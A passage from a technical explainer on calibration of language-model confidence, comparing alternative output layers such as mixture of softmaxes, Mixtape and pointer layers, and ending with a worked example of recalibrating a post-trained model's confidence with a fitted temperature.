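A program can also distort a model's confidence by discarding some of its probabilities. *The Silent Vote* (Badhe, Tiwari and Shah, 2026) studies classifiers that ask a model for one of a few labels. The program usually keeps only the probabilities of the label tokens and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the only labels are "joy" and "sadness", and the model gives "joy" 30%, "sadness" 2%, "thrilling" 20% and other words the rest. The program drops "thrilling" and the other words, then rescales "joy" to 94% and "sadness" to 6%.

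Badhe and colleagues instead let the 50 most likely tokens contribute to the labels. Each token adds its probability, multiplied by a weight, to a label's total. The weight is the token's cosine similarity to the label in the model's output embeddings, minus 0.8, or zero if the result is negative. They then rescale the totals. For Qwen3-1.7B, this reduced the ECE from 0.574 to about 0.07 when classifying emotions in Reddit comments, and from 0.482 to 0.108 when classifying toxic comments. A second small model, Phi-4-mini, improved by similar amounts.

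Lost synonyms may not explain all of the improvement. In the example, adding the 20% for "thrilling" to "joy" would raise the confidence in "joy" from 94% to 96%. Counting synonyms lowers confidence only when they favour a label other than the leading one.

The weights can also flatten the distribution without adding information, and anisotropy makes this more likely. If every pair of different tokens has a cosine similarity of 0.9, each label's probability counts toward its own score with a weight of 0.2 and toward every other label's score with a weight of 0.1. With only the two label tokens, "joy" gets 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.062 and "sadness" gets 0.034. The confidence in "joy" falls from 94% to 65%, even though the program has counted no synonyms. Badhe and colleagues acknowledge that highly anisotropic embeddings could add noise.

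Uniform flattening would leave the AUROC unchanged, but Qwen3's rose from 0.712 to 0.763 on the emotion labels, so the neighbouring tokens seem to carry some useful information. A comparison with a single fitted temperature would show how much of the drop in ECE comes from flattening alone. The output layer had already assigned probabilities to the synonyms, but the program that read the output did not use them.

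## Choosing a fix for the output layer, the embeddings or the calibration

Recalibration can't remove a rank limit, so researchers have proposed several replacements for the output layer itself. Most date from 2017 to 2023 and are now history, and as Godey and Artzi point out, new architectures still use the ordinary output layer. (Developers of closed models rarely describe their output layers, so there could be exceptions.)

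### Averaging several softmaxes

The mixture of softmaxes that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017 makes a prediction in four steps:

1. Multiply the hidden state by *K* learned matrices and pass each result through a tanh function, which gives *K* vectors $h_1, \dots, h_K$.
2. Apply the same output matrix and an ordinary softmax to each vector.
3. Compute *K* weights $\pi_k$ from the hidden state, so that they sum to 1.
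4. Average the *K* distributions with these weights.

$$p(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h_k)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h_k)}$$

The logarithm of a single softmax is the logit minus a constant, so the log probabilities satisfy the constraint equations. The logarithm of a sum of softmaxes doesn't simplify this way. In the three-token model with rows −1, 0 and 1, for example, every softmax satisfies $p_1 p_3 = p_2^2$. The hidden states 2.185 and −2.185 give (0.011, 0.100, 0.889) and (0.889, 0.100, 0.011). Their average is (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), which violates the equation and so can't come from a single softmax.

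The averaging has to come after the softmax. The average of 2.185 and −2.185 is 0, which would give each token a third. Yang and colleagues used a layer that averages too early, the mixture of contexts, as a control. It has the same extra matrices as the mixture of softmaxes, but it keeps the rank limit. These are the test perplexities:

| Output layer | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
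| Softmax | 58.95 | 65.40 |
| Mixture of contexts | 57.55 | 65.98 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 55.97 | 63.33 |

The control achieved almost half of the improvement in log loss on Penn Treebank and none of it on WikiText-2, so the extra matrices can't explain the whole gain. Parameter count can't explain it either, since the mixture models were about the same size as the ordinary ones. But the results depend heavily on the training settings. Training the ordinary softmax model with the mixture's settings raised its perplexity on Penn Treebank to 74.86.

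The largest gain came on a collection of about a billion words of news, where perplexity fell from 42.77 to 37.10, a reduction of 0.142 in log loss. Part of this gain may come from averaging itself, because the log loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of its components. Averaging separate models helps for the same reason.

Mixtures complicate recalibration a little. Suppose one component has a weight of 0.6 and gives tokens A and B 51% and 49%, while the other gives them 10% and 90%. The mixture then prefers B, at 65%. If we lower the temperature inside each component towards zero, A's probability approaches 60% and the mixture prefers A instead. A single temperature therefore has to be applied to the logarithm of the final probabilities, because applying it inside the components can change the order of the tokens.

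### The cost of ten softmaxes

A batch of 8,192 tokens with a vocabulary of 128,256 has about 1.05 billion logits, which take up 4.2 GB as 32-bit numbers. Ten components need 42 GB. If the program also keeps the exponentials and the probabilities, these figures triple to about 13 GB and 126 GB.

A program can save most of this memory by computing the logits in slices and discarding each slice after use, but it still has to do the arithmetic. A model with 8 billion parameters and a hidden size of 4,096 performs roughly 16 billion operations per token, about 1 billion of them in the output layer. Nine more softmaxes would add about 9.5 billion operations, or 60%. The much smaller networks of Yang and colleagues usually took two to three times as long to train with a mixture, and 6.4 times as long in the worst case.

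Two softmaxes need about as much arithmetic as one softmax of twice the width, so a fairer control for the mixture may be to expand the hidden state from 4,096 to 8,192 numbers with a nonlinear layer, then apply a single wide output matrix. This would raise the rank limit to 8,192 and add about 560 million parameters. The expansion has to be nonlinear because two consecutive linear maps are equivalent to one, which would leave the limit at 4,096.

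### One softmax with separate gates for each token

Two years later, Yang, Luong and colleagues, in *Mixtape*, found a cheaper way to get a high rank. Their layer combines the components before the softmax, as the mixture of contexts does, but each token has its own weights, called gates:

$$\text{logit}_v = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_{k,v}\,(w_v \cdot h_k)$$

If all tokens had the same gates, the sum would reduce to a single dot product and the rank limit would return. In the three-token model, the vectors 3.008 and −3.008 are enough to produce the distribution (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). The first token has gates of 0.25 and 0.75, the third has 0.75 and 0.25, and the logits are 1.504, 0 and 1.504.

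Mixtape always uses four components and computes their gates from three numbers between 0 and 1. If the numbers are *a*, *b* and *c*, the gates are *ab*, *a*(1 − *b*), (1 − *a*)*c* and (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). For example, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 give gates of 0.4, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.15. The gates always sum to 1, so the layer doesn't have to normalise them for each token.

Mixtape also saves time by sharing one set of gates among rare words. On the billion-word collection, a network with Mixtape took 1.4 times as long per batch as one with an ordinary softmax, while a mixture of seven softmaxes took 7.2 times as long. Mixtape's perplexity was also slightly better than the mixture's, at 36.52 against 37.10. On English-to-German translation, Mixtape scored 29.3 BLEU, compared with 29.0 for the softmax and 29.5 for a mixture of nine softmaxes.

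In these language models, only the most frequent 10% of words had their own gates, so the ordinary rank limit still applied among the other 90%. Giving every word its own gates raised perplexity from 36.52 to 36.77 on the billion-word collection and lowered it from 56.37 to 56.33 on Penn Treebank. Extra rank for rare words brought no clear benefit, either because it is unnecessary or because these words occur too rarely for a network to learn good gates.

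### Bending the logits

Another group of designs keeps the single hidden state and passes each logit through an increasing curve before the softmax. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, multiply each exponential by a sigmoid, a function that rises from 0 to 1:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)\,\sigma(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)\,\sigma(z_u)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token *v*. This is the same as replacing each $z_v$ with $2z_v - \log(1 + e^{z_v})$, whose slope falls from 2 for very negative logits to 1 for very positive ones. It therefore acts like a temperature of 0.5 among very low logits and a temperature of 1 among very high ones. It adds no parameters and hardly any computation. Over ten runs, the average perplexity fell from 57.0 to 56.6 on Penn Treebank, which is within the variation between runs, and from 64.7 to 64.2 on WikiText-2. Parthiban and colleagues found practically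 no difference on Penn Treebank.

Ganea and colleagues let the network learn the curve applied to the logits. They divide the range of logits into 100,000 intervals and learn a positive slope for each. Computing the curve takes two table lookups per logit, so an epoch of training on Penn Treebank took about 70 seconds, compared with 60 without the curve and 150 for a mixture of 15 softmaxes. Perplexity fell from 58.37 to 57.25 with the learned curve and to 56.43 with the mixture. On WikiText-2 the learned slopes ranged from 0.02 to 5.16, which corresponds to local temperatures between 50 and 0.19, so such a curve can change the model's confidence a great deal.

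But applying an increasing curve to the logits never changes their order. In the three-token model, the middle logit always lies between the other two, so no such curve can make the middle token the least likely. For the same reason, if the four rows form an exact parallelogram, the curve can't put both "king" and "woman" ahead of both "queen" and "man".

The Gemma 2 models already have a layer of this kind. Their soft-capping is a fixed increasing curve, so it also lifts the rank limit, yet Gemma 2 2B had the worst calibration in Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The cap may not have caused this, but lifting the rank limit this way didn't guarantee good calibration.

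### More hidden states and pointers to the context

A mixture of softmaxes computes all its vectors from one hidden state. Chang and McCallum argue that if one of these vectors determines the hidden state, it also determines the others. The vectors then can't point at "woman" and "king" in one context and at "woman" and "knight" in another. This is strictly true only if the vector for "woman" is identical in both contexts, and small differences leave some freedom.

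Their multi-facet softmax, the richer layer from the GPT-2 experiments, makes two changes. It also reads a block of nine hidden states, taken from the last three positions and three successive layers. And it splits the vocabulary into four groups, each with its own vector in the first of the softmaxes:

$$p(v) = \pi_1\,\frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h_{1,g(v)})}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h_{1,g(u)})} \;+\; \sum_{k=2}^{K} \pi_k\,\frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h_k)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h_k)}$$

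Here *g*(*v*) is the group of token *v*. The groups add little computation, because each token still needs only one dot product in that softmax. An exact parallelogram restricts this softmax only if all four words are in the same group. The layer assigns tokens to groups in rotation by vocabulary index, so the chance that all four share a group is about 1 in 64.

The version with three softmaxes needs about three times the arithmetic of an ordinary output layer. Chang and McCallum report that their method improves perplexity about twice as much as a mixture of softmaxes does, but the gain is still only 0.02 to 0.03 in log loss.

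Pointer networks use the fact that likely next words have often appeared already. In the classic form, the model computes attention weights $a_i$ over the earlier positions and mixes them with the ordinary softmax:

$$p(v) = \lambda\, p_{\text{softmax}}(v) + (1-\lambda) \sum_{i:\,x_i = v} a_i$$

The sum runs over the positions where token *v* occurs. In the jester's sentence, "woman" and "king" both appear in the context, while "queen" and "man" do not. Suppose an exact parallelogram forces the softmax to give each word 25%. If λ is 0.4 and the pointer splits its weight evenly between "woman" and "king", these two words get 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 40% each and the other two get 10% each, which is the distribution the softmax could not produce.

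Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023) built simplified versions of this idea in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*. In GPT-2, these were faster than a mixture of softmaxes and significantly better at predicting the next word. In a small summarisation model, the best version raised factCC, an automatic score for whether a summary agrees with its source, by 2 points on two sets of news articles. A pointer helps only with words that the context contains, so it would not help with an open question that has many plausible answers. The copying layer in *Copy-Paste Language Models* is a recent version of this idea.

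### Building tokens from shared pieces

Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras (2026), in *MultiHashFormer*, replace the row for each token with a combination of shared vectors. The layer works as follows:

1. Several hash functions, which act like fixed random assignments, give each token a short list of bucket numbers. "Cat" might be 12, 40, 56 and "map" might be 99, 40, 3. No two tokens have the same list.
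2. The hidden state gives every bucket a score for the first position in the list, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
3. A small network combines the hidden state with the average bucket vector, weighted by these probabilities. The result scores the buckets for the second position, and so on.
4. The probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its buckets, rescaled so that all real tokens together sum to 1.

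Rescaling cancels the denominators of the separate softmaxes. If $c_i$ is the vector at position *i* and $b_i(v)$ is the token's bucket there, this leaves

$$p(v) \;\propto\; \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{H} c_i \cdot w^{(i)}_{b_i(v)}\Bigr)$$

This is an ordinary softmax with a hidden size of *H* times *D*, except that tokens share parts of their rows. For the 1-billion-parameter model, which has a hidden size of 2,048, four hash functions raise the rank limit to 8,192. But all four vectors are functions of the same 2,048 numbers, so the set of reachable distributions gains no dimensions.

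The models used a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. These are accuracies on LAMBADA:

| Size | Standard | Standard with extra layers | Three hash functions | Four hash functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 15.3% | 19.6% | 16.4% | 18.8% |
| 1 billion | 30.4% | 30.7% | 35.8% | 35.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.6% | not tested | not tested | 37.3% |

The version with three hash functions has as many parameters as the standard model, so extra capacity doesn't explain its advantage at 1 billion parameters. But at 100 million, adding ordinary layers worked better. The result at 3 billion is doubtful because the standard model did worse than the smaller one, which suggests a problem with its training. Each design was also trained only once at each of the two larger sizes.

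Xue and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the higher rank. But their design also changes the input embeddings, which share the bucket vectors, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the output layer. The design adds little processing time, at least at this vocabulary size. Processing a LAMBADA example took 97.4 milliseconds, compared with 96.4 for the standard model.

### Better predictions without a test of calibration

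| Output layer | Year | Result with softmax | Result with new layer | Main cost | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2017 | Perplexity 42.77 | 37.10 | One full softmax per component | Not measured |
| Sigsoftmax | 2018 | Perplexity 64.7 | 64.2 | Almost none | Not measured |
| Mixtape | 2019 | Perplexity 42.77 | 36.52 | 1.4 times the time per batch | Not measured |
| Learned curve | 2019 | Perplexity 65.22 | 64.86 | 1.25 times the time per epoch | No known test |
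| Multi-facet softmax | 2022 | Perplexity 18.72 | 18.29 | Three softmaxes | No known test |
| Pointer layers | 2023 | factCC score | 2 points higher | Small loss of speed | No known test |
| MultiHashFormer | 2026 | LAMBADA accuracy 30.4% | 35.8% | About 1% more time per example | Not measured |

(The perplexities come from different collections of text, so only the two numbers in the same row are comparable.)

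The closest thing to a calibration test is an artificial experiment by Ganea and colleagues. They drew 100,000 random distributions and fitted a free hidden state to each, with a shared output matrix. In most settings, the learned curves came closer to the true distributions than either a softmax or a mixture, especially with a small hidden size and a large vocabulary. The experiment tests whole distributions, not only the top token. But random distributions have none of the regularities of language, so they probably exaggerate the need for a richer layer.

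A lower perplexity can come from better calibration or from extracting more information. One could separate the two with fairly little compute by freezing a trained network, training a softmax and a mixture on top of it with the same text, and then fitting the same recalibration maps to each. If the mixture's advantage disappears after recalibration, it came from better calibration. If it remains, the mixture was probably extracting more information, although the maps could also have failed to correct some of the softmax's calibration errors.

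Most of these layers also leave the gradient limit in place. Multi-facet softmax loosens it because its input vector is twice as long, with half the entries coming from other hidden states. For the smallest GPT-2, that raises the limit to 1,536 directions, for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

### Cheaper remedies

Widening the hidden state raises both limits. Yang and colleagues rejected this in 2017 because wider models overfitted their small datasets. That objection is weaker for current models, which are trained on most of their text about once. But the benefit shrinks with size, as it did in Godey and Artzi's eight models. A smaller vocabulary also helps, and byte-level models avoid the rank limit, but their sequences are much longer, as Xue and colleagues point out.

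If the probabilities are simply too high or too low, recalibration takes far less work than changing the output layer or the embeddings. Fitting a temperature requires a few hundred questions with known answers and no retraining. It can't add information, so it won't help a model that is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

Label smoothing and rewards based on a proper scoring rule can also reduce overconfidence, but both require a training run. Coupled Adam also requires a training run, and it hardly changes the log loss.

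Fitting a temperature is a sensible first step even if it seems unlikely to be enough, because it takes minutes and the remaining errors help to narrow down the cause.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post-trained model has a high ECE, but its base model doesn't | Post-training | Compare both on the same questions and fit a temperature | Temperature, or post-training with a proper scoring rule |
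| Written confidence is poor, but token probabilities or probes do well | The model hasn't learned to report what it encodes | Compare the ECE and AUROC of each on the same answers | A map for the written numbers, or training on stated confidence |
| ECE is low, but right and wrong answers get similar confidence | The score contains little information about the answer | Compute the AUROC and Brier score | A probe, repeated sampling or further training |
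| An implausible word outranks one of two plausible words | Nearly dependent rows, or a badly chosen hidden state | Run the linear program for chosen tokens | A mixture or pointer layer if the program fails, more training if it succeeds |
| Embeddings have a high cosine similarity | A shared mean | Subtract the mean row and check that the probabilities stay the same | None for probabilities; subtract the mean before comparing vectors |
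| A small model gets worse late in training | Unclear; possibly the architecture or a narrow output layer | Train models that differ only in the suspected part | An earlier checkpoint, or a wider model |
| Long generations become incoherent | Unlikely tokens that lead to unfamiliar contexts | Compare entropy with log loss at each position | Truncation or a lower temperature, with some loss of variety |
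| A classifier is far too sure of its labels | The program drops probability given to other words | Add up the probability outside the labels | Count synonyms, then fit a temperature |

Suppose a company wants to use the confidence of a post-trained model to decide which answers a person should review. On 1,000 four-option questions, the base model has an ECE of 0.02. The post-trained model gives these results:

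| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence at temperature 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97% | 82% | 82% |
| 500 | 83% | 61% | 61% |

The model's ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.185, which matches the first row of the symptom table. A rank limit is very unlikely to matter for four letters, so a new output layer would be a poor first choice.

The next step is to fit a temperature on half of the questions and test it on the other half. For simplicity, suppose that the three other options always share the remaining probability equally and that confidence is the same within each group. At 97% confidence, the top letter's logit is then 4.57 above the others. Dividing by 1.75 reduces the gap to 2.61, which corresponds to 82% confidence. The same temperature reduces 83% to 61%, so a single temperature corrects both groups. With only 500 test questions, even a perfectly calibrated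 model would show an ECE of about 0.02 by chance, so there would be no reason to aim lower.

The company should use this temperature only to read the confidence. Generating text with it would let many more odd words through.

If the group at 83% had been right 90% of the time, no single temperature would have worked, and the company would have needed a more flexible recalibration map or separate temperatures for different subjects. If both groups had been right 71% of the time, recalibration could only have set every confidence to 71%, which wouldn't have helped the company choose which answers to review. It would have needed a probe or further training.

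The temperature also doesn't correct percentages that the model writes out. For those, the company can record how often the model is right when it writes "95%" and show the reviewer that frequency instead. The company should repeat both checks on its own customers' questions, since neither correction is sure to carry over from exam questions to other subjects or to free text.
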